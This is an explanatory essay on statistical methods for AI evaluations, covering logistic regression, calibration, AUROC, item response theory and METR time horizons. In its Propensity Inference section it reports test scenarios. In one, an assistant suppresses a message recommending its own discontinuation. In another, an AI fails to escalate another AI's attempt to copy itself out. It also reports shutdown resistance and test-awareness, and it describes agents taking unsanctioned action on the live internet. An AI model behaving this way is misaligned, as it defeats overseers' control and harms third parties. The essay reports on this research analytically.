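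In *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, Norton and Dowd (2018) explain why a logistic regression's coefficients depend on which features it includes. They assume a hidden continuous score that produces an event when it crosses a threshold. Logistic regression can only estimate a feature's effect on that score divided by σ, the spread of the variation in the score that the features don't explain. Adding any feature that helps explain the outcome shrinks σ and enlarges the other coefficients, even if the new feature is unrelated to the old ones. They conclude that analysts should not compare odds ratios between studies, or between regressions with different features.

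This matters for AI evaluations because AI models differ in how consistently they behave. If a setup feature has a coefficient of 1.0 for one AI model and 0.5 for another, the first may respond more strongly to the feature, or its behaviour may be less erratic.

Norton and Dowd usually prefer average marginal effects, which are changes in probability averaged over the data. *What's the Risk?* (Kleinman and Norton, 2009) describes how to calculate them from a fitted logistic regression. The analyst predicts every run twice, once as if the notice were absent and once as if it were present, and averages each set of predictions. In the invented data, the averages are 6.7% without the notice and 3.3% with it, whether or not the regression includes separate intercepts for the AI models. The difference between the two averages is a risk difference, which is more useful for estimating how many incidents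 to expect or deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. An odds ratio is more convenient for summarising an effect across tests with very different base rates, provided the odds ratio is roughly constant across them.

### Prediction and cause

A coefficient describes how the odds differ between runs that differ in one feature but match on the others in the equation. Whether it also measures a causal effect depends on how the feature got its values.

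Evaluators assign setup features themselves. If they do so at random, or run every combination on the same questions as An and colleagues did, the runs with and without a notice don't differ systematically in any other way. The difference in failures is then an effect of the notice within that test. However, the estimate applies to the notice's specific wording and may not hold for oversight in general. Random assignment also doesn't protect against a judge whose errors depend on the feature.

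Nobody assigns release dates or developers to AI models at random, and these features are correlated. Suppose that 13 of the 15 newest AI models in the invented data are also among the 15 with the highest capability scores. Only four of the 30 AI models are then new and weak or old and strong, and a regression with both features has to use those four to separate their effects. The two coefficients could be large, opposite in sign and meaningless, while the predicted probabilities remain good for other AI models that follow the same pattern but would be unreliable for a recent, weak one.

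Developer and capability overlap closely in the 23 AI models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested. All the Meta models fall in the lowest of the four capability groups and all the Google models in the second, while the top two groups contain only Anthropic and OpenAI models. A change between the second and third groups might reflect capability or the replacement of three Google models by four from Anthropic. The researchers also used release date and developer to group some AI models that had no capability measurement.

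*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that many central decisions in developing language models are causal tasks. A developer deciding whether to add an oversight notice would learn more from a randomised experiment on a few AI models than from a regression across hundreds of published scores.

### The Propensity Inference study

*Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the largest application of these methods to unwanted behaviour. It covers 23 AI models in 11 environments. The event it models is unsanctioned behaviour, meaning an action that violates norms or human intentions. In one environment, an AI assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, an AI model working as a security analyst could fail to escalate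 a report of another AI model trying to copy itself to an outside system.

The researchers divided their 12 setup features into two groups, a division they describe as a judgement call. One group, the strategic features, changes how far unsanctioned behaviour would serve an AI model's goals. These features come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gain resources.

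| Strategic features | Non-strategic features |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the system prompt | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions |
| A conflict between the AI model's goal and the humans' | Instructions to act independently or consult humans |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI model | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
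| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Claims about who can read its reasoning | Label for its reasoning section |

The researchers did not give every value the same chance in the random draws. Goal conflict was present in 75% of draws, for instance, because they expected it to produce more events. A few features could not vary in some environments. The equation was

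*P*(unsanctioned action) = 1/(1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)))

Here *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the features, and each function *c* assigns a coefficient to every value a feature can take. In regressions that combined several AI models or environments, each pairing of model and environment had its own intercept *b*, while the feature effects were shared. A high base rate of the behaviour in one pairing therefore did not by itself distort the coefficients. The regressions were Bayesian, so each coefficient had a prior distribution and was estimated as a range of plausible values.

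To compare the two groups of features, the researchers fitted four regressions to each AI model's data: one with the strategic features, one with the non-strategic features, one with all 12 and one with intercepts only. Let *A*′, *B*′ and *C*′ be the gains in log-likelihood of the first three over the last. The strategic share is

(*A*′ − *B*′ + *C*′)/(2*C*′)

If the strategic features alone gain 60 units, the non-strategic features alone gain 50 and all 12 together gain 100, then the strategic features contribute 60 when they are added first and 100 − 50 = 50 when they are added last. The average is 55, so the strategic share is 55%, which matches the formula.

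In the real data, the share was slightly over half on average, and most of the 17 AI models with enough evidence lay between 30% and 70%. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that a different choice of features might have produced a different split, so the number itself means little. It is also a share of only the variation that the regressions explained, which was often far from all of it. In a check on selected pairings, an equation with extra features specific to each environment captured about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 features alone often captured much less.

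Four features had the largest individual effects: a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against misaligned actions, and instructions about independence. Giving an AI model a goal or a goal conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. Where either feature had a clear effect on a single AI model in a single environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Human review had clear effects less often, and their direction was less consistent, so the halving of failures in the invented data should not be taken as typical. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that AI models don't carefully calculate consequences. However, the researchers caution that they conveyed this feature more subtly than goal conflicts, which they often described over several paragraphs.

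The strategic share showed no clear trend with capability. More capable AI models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but this trend depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a hardware purchase. Claude 4.5 models often asked for confirmation first, and the judge recorded that as unsanctioned. When the researchers removed this environment and three others with debatable outcomes, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the two most capable groups. The trend is therefore weak evidence of growing misalignment, since much of it depends on whether asking for confirmation counts as unsanctioned.

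The results may not fully carry over to ordinary use for two further reasons. First, the researchers took precautions against circular analysis, in which the search for a behaviour biases later estimates of its causes, but the environments they had reworked to elicit the behaviour remained contrived. Second, some AI models noticed that they were being tested. An AI judge found that Claude Opus 4.5 suspected this or was certain of it in 30% of 6,794 transcripts. Goal conflict made Claude 4.5 models more likely to voice such suspicions, so part of its effect on behaviour could be a reaction to an apparent test. The data were too weak to determine how awareness changed behaviour.

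In its summary, UK AISI interprets the results as support for the view that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. The paper, however, states that it provides no direct evidence on such deeper questions, and the fragility of the goal-conflict result supports this more cautious reading. Random assignment shows that a feature changed behaviour, but not why. In *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a member of the team proposes judging future work by how accurately it predicts behaviour in environments not used to fit the model.

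### Relative effects and absolute rates

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that researchers should study how behaviour changes and give less weight to how often it occurs. If an AI model resists shutdown in a test designed to produce resistance, the rate alone doesn't show whether it has a drive for self-preservation or a general weakness to contrived prompts. Removing the threat and checking whether the resistance declines can help separate the two. The argument is convincing for their data, because the 21% rate of unsanctioned behaviour across all runs depends on how hard they tuned the environments, how often they drew each feature value and which pairings they sampled most.

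This argument supports measuring changes, but a difference in percentage points is also a change. Their preference for odds ratios rests on a separate claim, that a four-point rise matters more when the behaviour is rare. That is reasonable for comparing influences on an AI model, but such a rise adds 40 incidents per thousand runs whatever the starting rate. Their rule of thumb that doubling the odds roughly doubles the rate works only for rare behaviour. In the environment where AI models had to flag an incorrect automated decision, the average rate was 48%. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 58%, an increase of about a fifth.

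People who decide whether to release or shut down a system need to know how often it will do harm. UK AISI faced such a decision after running one cyber security challenge 122 times across several AI models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute declared a security incident and did not need to compare conditions to do so.

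Reporting both relative and absolute effects takes little extra work. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* notes that the CONSORT guidelines for medical trials recommend it for yes-or-no outcomes. For the invented data, a report would give the odds ratio of 2.07 alongside the failure rates of 6.7% without the notice and 3.3% with it, a difference of about 33 failures per 1,000 runs. If the same odds ratio held for a company whose agent fails in 0.1% of real tasks with the notice, which the test cannot establish, removing the notice would add only about one failure per 1,000 tasks.

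## Discrimination, calibration and scoring rules

Logistic regression, like most statistical models for binary outcomes, gives each run a predicted probability of the event. Analysts judge these predictions on discrimination and calibration, and predictions can be good on one but poor on the other. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank events above non-events. Calibration is how closely they match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the runs with a predicted probability of 10% should be events.

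### Ranking runs with AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of events with predictions above a threshold against the share of non-events above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random event has a higher prediction than a random non-event, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a constant prediction has an AUROC of 0.5.

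AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, as a small invented example shows.

| Outcome of the run | Prediction set A | Prediction set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| **AUROC** | 1 | 1 |
| **Brier score** | 0.045 | 0.241 |

Both sets rank every run that failed above every run that did not, so both have a perfect AUROC. But set B gives 54% to a run that failed and 53% to one that did not, so its predictions are almost useless for deciding which runs to worry about unless someone knows what threshold to use. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, distinguishes the two sets. Predicting 50% for every run would score 0.25, and set B barely improves on that.

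### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is proper. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the prediction is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the randomness of the outcome, which no forecaster can change. The second is zero only when *q* = *p*, so predicting a value above or below *p* makes the expected score worse.

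Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. In the invented data set, the six AI models that fail do so in 25% of their runs. An honest prediction of 25% for those runs has an average absolute error of 0.375, while a prediction of zero has an error of 0.25. An analyst who chose between statistical models by absolute error would therefore pick one that never predicts a failure. Accuracy, the share of runs for which the prediction falls on the correct side of a 50% threshold, has a similar fault, since predicting "no failure" for all 1,200 runs is 95% accurate.

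The other common proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Analysts often reverse its sign and average it over runs, which gives the log loss. This equals the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of runs, so maximum likelihood minimises log loss on the data used for fitting.

The Brier score and log loss can penalize errors on rare failures very differently. Suppose a failure has a true probability of 1% and a statistical model predicts 0.01%. This underestimate raises the expected Brier score by about 1% and the expected log loss by about 65%. Log loss is the better choice if such an underestimate would matter. However, a few mislabelled runs can dominate log loss, and it becomes infinite if a single event occurs after being given a probability of exactly zero.

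*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) notes that every proper scoring rule weights decision thresholds, and that the Brier score weights them equally. Murphy diagrams plot the loss at each threshold.

### Checking calibration

The simplest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. If a statistical model predicts an average failure rate of 8% and 5% of runs fail, it overestimates the risk on average.

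Predictions can be right on average but too extreme, or too timid. To test for this, an analyst fits a logistic regression to the outcomes with the log-odds of the prediction as its only feature:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the prediction

The coefficient *b* is the calibration slope, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, a typical result of overfitting. For example, with a slope of 0.63 and *a* at zero, runs given a 90% chance of passing actually pass 80% of the time, and those given a 10% chance pass 20% of the time. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high on average.

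A calibration plot gives more detail by plotting observed frequency against predicted probability. If calibration is perfect, the curve follows the diagonal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers, recommend a smooth curve and cite a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events to draw it precisely. The invented data set has 1,140 non-events but only 60 events (the failures), so its analyst should use only the intercept and slope. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, because it depends on arbitrary groups, has little statistical power, and gives a *p*-value that doesn't show the type or size of the error.

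The strictest standard of calibration requires a correct probability for every combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian. In the invented data, a prediction of 25% for every run of the six failing AI models is correct for those runs as a group, but it does not meet this standard because the rate is 33% without the oversight notice and 17% with it.

There is good evidence from medicine that calibration can matter more than a small advantage in ranking. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease in two million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. With treatment recommended above a 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. An AI developer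 who uses a predictor to send every task above some level of risk to a human reviewer could also waste effort if it overestimates risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, cites systematic appraisals which found that medical studies of machine-learning predictions omit calibration more often than any other measure.

### Expected calibration error

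Machine-learning papers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the runs into bins by their predictions, usually ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap between the average prediction and the event rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of runs:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |average prediction in bin *k* − event rate in bin *k*|

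ECE is unreliable in small samples because chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Even if every predicted probability is correct, and the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected ECE is about 0.10 with 100 runs, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.08 from 100 runs is therefore no evidence of poor calibration. An analyst can find the baseline for a particular data set by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the predictions and calculating the ECE each time.

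Rare failures cause a different problem, since nearly all the predictions may fall into the lowest bin. If half the runs have a predicted failure rate of 1% and the other half 9%, but the true rates are the other way round, the average prediction and the actual failure rate in the bin are both 5%. ECE is then zero, even though the statistical model gives the riskier runs the lower predictions. Bins with equal numbers of runs would expose this error, as would a calibration slope, which would be negative.

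### Two traps in the invented data

The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, and an analyst can separate the two by grouping runs that have the same prediction. If group *k* has *n*ₖ runs, a prediction of *f*ₖ and an event rate of *o*ₖ, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ*o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero if every group's prediction equals its event rate. The second is the refinement term, which is small if the predictions sort the runs into groups where the event almost always or almost never happens. The table applies the formula to five sets of predictions for the invented data.

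| Prediction for each run (invented data) | AUROC | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 6.7% without the notice, 3.3% with it | 0.59 | 0 | 0.0472 | 0.0472 |
| 25% for the six AI models that fail, 0% for the rest | 0.92 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| 50% for the six AI models that fail, 0% for the rest | 0.92 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0500 |
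| For the six, 33% without the notice and 17% with it; 0% for the rest | 0.94 | 0 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 |

If 5% of runs fail, always predicting a 5% chance of failure gives a Brier score of 0.0475, which is low only because failures are rare. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The constant 5% predictions are also perfectly calibrated in the first three senses that Van Calster and colleagues describe, but they contain no information about which runs will fail.

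A Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a constant prediction on the same data. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's Brier score to the constant prediction's. It is 0 for the constant prediction, 0.21 for the third row and 0.24 for the last. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure by Winkler because raw Brier scores are hard to compare between AI models with different success rates.

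A high AUROC can also be misleading. If an analyst flags every result from the six failing AI models, the flagged group contains all 60 failures and 180 of the 1,140 non-failures. A randomly chosen failure ranks above the 960 unflagged non-failures and ties with the other 180, so AUROC is (960 + 90)/1,140 = 0.92. Within the six AI models, the predictions are all equal and AUROC is 0.5, so the flags don't help predict which setups fail. They also don't help predict results for a 31st AI model, because the analyst identified the six from their failures.

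Taking the notice into account raises the overall AUROC only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94, but raises it from 0.50 to 0.61 within the six AI models. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of test conditions should therefore calculate AUROC separately within each AI model. Even then, AUROC is a poor measure of a feature's importance. The notice halves the failure rate, but its AUROC on its own is only 0.59, because most runs without the notice don't fail either.

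The fourth row shows that poor calibration can outweigh good ranking in the Brier score. Predicting 50% instead of 25% for the six AI models leaves AUROC at 0.92 but makes the Brier score worse than that of the constant prediction.

### Precision and recall for rare failures

AUROC can also hide how many false alarms a reviewer would face. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real events, and recall is the share of real events that are flagged. Flagging all 240 runs of the six AI models gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. Flagging only the 120 of those runs without the notice lowers recall to 67% and raises precision to 33%.

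When failures are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, as with an imperfect judge. If a threshold catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of other runs, precision is 49% when 5% of runs fail but only 1.8% when 0.1% do. AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares failures with other runs regardless of how many there are of each. Precision at a stated recall is usually more informative for rare failures, but it is hard to compare between tests with different failure rates, because flagging runs at random gives a precision equal to the failure rate.

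The best threshold depends on costs. If reviewing a run costs $5 and prevents a failure that would cost $100, review is worthwhile whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeds 5%, provided the predictions are calibrated.

### Recalibration

An analyst can often correct poor calibration without building a new statistical model. One method, Platt scaling, uses the equation for the calibration slope. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* on data not used in the original fit, then replaces each prediction's log-odds with *a* + *b* times the old value. If *b* is positive, the ranking and AUROC stay the same.

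Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that the true rate never falls as the prediction rises. Suppose three equally large groups have predictions of 10%, 20% and 30%, but event rates of 5%, 25% and 15%. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a prediction of 20%. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. In the fourth row of the table above, isotonic regression would change 50% to 25% and leave 0% unchanged, lowering the Brier score from 0.0500 to 0.0375. It would not improve the refinement term, because it adds no information about which flagged runs will fail.

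With few events, isotonic regression can fit steps to noise, so Platt scaling is usually safer for a data set with 60 failures. Van Calster and colleagues suggest re-estimating only the intercept first, and all the coefficients only if the new sample is fairly large. They describe a logistic regression for coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 in Innsbruck. In Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its calibration slope was 0.63, so it overestimated the risk even though the disease was more common there than in the original data. Refitting the coefficients improved its calibration.

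Analysts sometimes give rare events extra weight when fitting a statistical model so that it doesn't ignore them, but this can cause miscalibration. In the invented data, a weight of 19 for each failure would balance the two classes, but it would also multiply the predicted odds by about 19 and turn a prediction of 5% into one of 50%. Recalibration doesn't always fix this. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports that the highest predictions remained too extreme even after isotonic regression, and attributes this to class weighting.

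### ADeLe

The most detailed test of these measures on AI evaluations comes from work on assessors. An assessor is a statistical model that predicts how an AI model will do on a task before the AI model attempts it, whereas a judge needs a finished transcript. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built assessors for 15 AI models from a set of questions called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

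ADeLe has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 types of task. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales describe general abilities the question calls for, such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth feature records how hard the answer is to guess, which depends mainly on whether the question is multiple-choice. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a human consensus, averaging 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

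For each AI model, the researchers trained a random forest on these 19 features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by a series of tests, such as whether the logical-reasoning demand is above 3. They compared this method with a random forest that used the average of the GloVe embeddings (numerical codes for words) in each question, and with a version of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success directly from the question's text.

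All three were tested in three increasingly difficult settings. In the first, the held-out questions came from the same mix of tasks as the training data. The second held out entire task types, and the third held out entire benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report the full results in a preprint with the same title, using averages that give more weight to more accurate AI models.

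| Assessor | Same mix of tasks: AUROC (ECE) | New task types: AUROC (ECE) | New benchmarks: AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on demand ratings | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.75 (0.037) |
| Random forest on word embeddings | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.48 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.84 (0.043) | 0.79 (0.075) | 0.69 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned LLaMA does, but they give much better probabilities. Once someone has rated the questions, training also takes far less time, at about 4 seconds on a laptop processor for each AI model against roughly 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand ratings have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where the embeddings are useless and LLaMA's calibration error is three times that of the demand ratings.

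The demand-based assessor is well calibrated on familiar tasks, and this is not an artefact of binning. Its ECE for GPT-4o is 0.014. Given the number of questions per bin shown in Zhou and colleagues' supplement, even a perfectly calibrated assessor would be expected to score about 0.007. Some points in their calibration plots can be ignored because they represent only one to three questions.

Each assessor covers a single AI model, so the AUROC of 0.84 can't come from flagging weak AI models, as the 0.92 in the invented data does. It may partly come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so an assessor that only recognised the benchmark would rank questions fairly well. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks could also help explain why the embeddings' AUROC for GPT-4o fell to 0.40 on new benchmarks,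 worse than chance. If an assessor has learned nothing useful, its predictions stay near the average of its training data. Removing an easy benchmark from that data lowers the average, so when researchers pool the results, easy questions get slightly lower predictions than hard ones.

It is less certain how well ADeLe's results would carry over to current AI models. The strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, had one of the larger drops in AUROC, from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a shortage of very hard questions and partly to benchmarks that cover different combinations of demands. The shortage would be worse for today's much stronger models, which would fail few of these questions. The researchers also removed over a quarter of the original questions, mostly because of doubts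 about their quality or grading, so evaluators with messier data should expect less accurate predictions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for AI models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B. This probably misreads AUROC as accuracy. The assessors for those two AI models had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.88 means that the assessor ranks a random success above a random failure 88% of the time, not that 88% of its predictions are correct.

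### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues obtained much weaker results with PredictaBoard, a benchmark for pairs of AI models and assessors. They trained assessors on the results of 41 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 11,383 questions in their data. For each model, they combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three types of classifier, which gave 492 pairs in total. Most assessors ranked new questions from the same test only slightly better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

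The gap between PredictaBoard's figures and ADeLe's 0.84 is probably largely due to the choice of test. MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark, so an assessor can't improve its predictions by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Even ADeLe's word embeddings, which are similar to the features PredictaBoard's assessors used, reached 0.81 across 20 benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different AI models and embeddings. Still, PredictaBoard's figures are the more realistic guide for predicting individual results within one benchmark.

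PredictaBoard ranks pairs of an AI model and an assessor by how useful the assessor's predictions are for avoiding errors. The assessor rejects the questions with the lowest predicted chance of success, and the score is the largest share of questions the AI model can keep while its error rate stays below a limit. Ranking by the assessor's quality alone would reward pairs whose AI model always fails, because such a model is perfectly predictable. In the invented data, rejecting all runs of the six failing AI models would keep 80% of runs and leave no failures. Real assessors did far worse at strict limits. The best pairs kept a good share of questions when the error limit was 20%, but the share dropped sharply at 10% and 5%, and the pairs that did best at one limit were often not the best at another.

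## Statistical models with task difficulty and AI ability

ADeLe and PredictaBoard fit a separate assessor to each AI model, so one AI model's results on a task do not help to predict another's. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, uses the results of all the AI models together. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts success from the difference between the two.

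### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version, the Rasch model, is a logistic regression with one coefficient for each AI model and one for each task:

log-odds of success = *θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ

Here *θ*ⱼ is the ability of AI model *j* and *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of task *i*. An AI model with an ability of 2 has log-odds of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 1, which is a 73% chance of success. Its chance is 27% on a task with a difficulty of 3. Any model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

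Unlike a raw pass rate, an ability estimate accounts for the difficulty of the tasks an AI model attempted. AI models that attempted different tasks can therefore be compared, provided the sets of tasks overlap or results from other AI models link them. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted an IRT model to several benchmarks at once, with results for only 51% of the pairs of AI model and task. It excluded hacking challenges that no AI model had solved, since those results can't show how hard a task is beyond the fact that every model failed it.

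The two-parameter version adds a slope for each task:

log-odds of success = *a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)

When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, a slope of 2 gives an 88% chance of success and a slope of 0.5 gives 62%. Results on a task with a slope of zero contain no information about ability. Psychologists call the slope the task's discrimination, which is different from the discrimination that AUROC measures. If more capable AI models fail a task more often than weaker ones, its slope is negative and the task is probably faulty.

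The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same. In the two-parameter version, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of zero therefore doesn't mean no ability, and software usually fixes the scale by setting the average to zero. To give the scale a meaning, Liu and colleagues compared their estimated difficulties with the time people needed for the same tasks. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

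The same equations work for safety tests, where *θ* describes how prone an AI model is to the unwanted behaviour and *b* describes how strongly a scenario discourages it.

### Features in place of labels

A Rasch model estimates difficulty only for tasks in its data, so it can't predict the result on a new task, and it doesn't explain why one task is harder than another. Explanatory IRT addresses both problems by predicting difficulty from features such as subject, length or the demand ratings in ADeLe. It can also predict ability from features such as release date, or treat ability as the sum of contributions from the AI model and its scaffold.

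Features also reduce the number of coefficients. For a benchmark of 228 tasks, a regression on human completion time replaces 228 difficulties with a single slope. Features improve accuracy most for tasks with few results. Once dozens of AI models have attempted a task, its difficulty can be estimated better from their results than from any description of the task.

Tasks with identical features can differ greatly in difficulty. An explanatory IRT model can allow for this with a random effect, an adjustment to each task's difficulty drawn from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. To predict the result on a new task, the analyst averages the success rate over that distribution. Suppose half the tasks with certain features have log-odds of 4 for some AI model, and the other half have log-odds of 0. The average log-odds of 2 corresponds to an 88% success rate, but the actual rate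 is the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known application of these ideas is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, take people between a second and 30 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of skilled professionals' times on successful attempts. AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

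For each AI model, METR fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time *t*:

log-odds of success = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*. An AI model with a two-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

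The curve crosses 80% at a task length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading AI models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's equation differs from the two-parameter IRT model in two ways. It bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes people, so an AI model's horizon doesn't depend on how other AI models performed. It also has one slope per AI model instead of one per task, so it needs fewer coefficients because there are far fewer AI models than tasks.

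A two-hour time horizon means that an AI model has about an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, and these groups can't be distinguished by human time alone.

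### Checking the shape of the curve

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. An analyst can check this by grouping tasks of similar length and comparing the observed success rates with the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, give or take 15 points, and on none at two- to four-hour tasks. The fitted curve was below the first rate and above the second, and put the horizon at 59 minutes.

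Results on tasks far from a model's time horizon can also change the estimated horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note published by METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even occasional failures there sharply lower the likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation therefore fits a shallower curve, which stays above 50% for longer and falls below 80% sooner. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and the 50% horizon is shorter.

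Barry tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a ceiling of 99.5% on the chance of success, and local averages with no assumed equation. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

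Barry compared the alternatives by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. An ordinary logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model was the most accurate. AI models may well differ in their true slopes, but the data were too limited for separate estimates to improve the predictions.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems that require both mathematics and programming. It fitted METR's logistic curve and an exponential curve, which follows if an AI model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. The table shows how these two plausible curves can diverge for a hypothetical AI model, with a logistic slope of 1.

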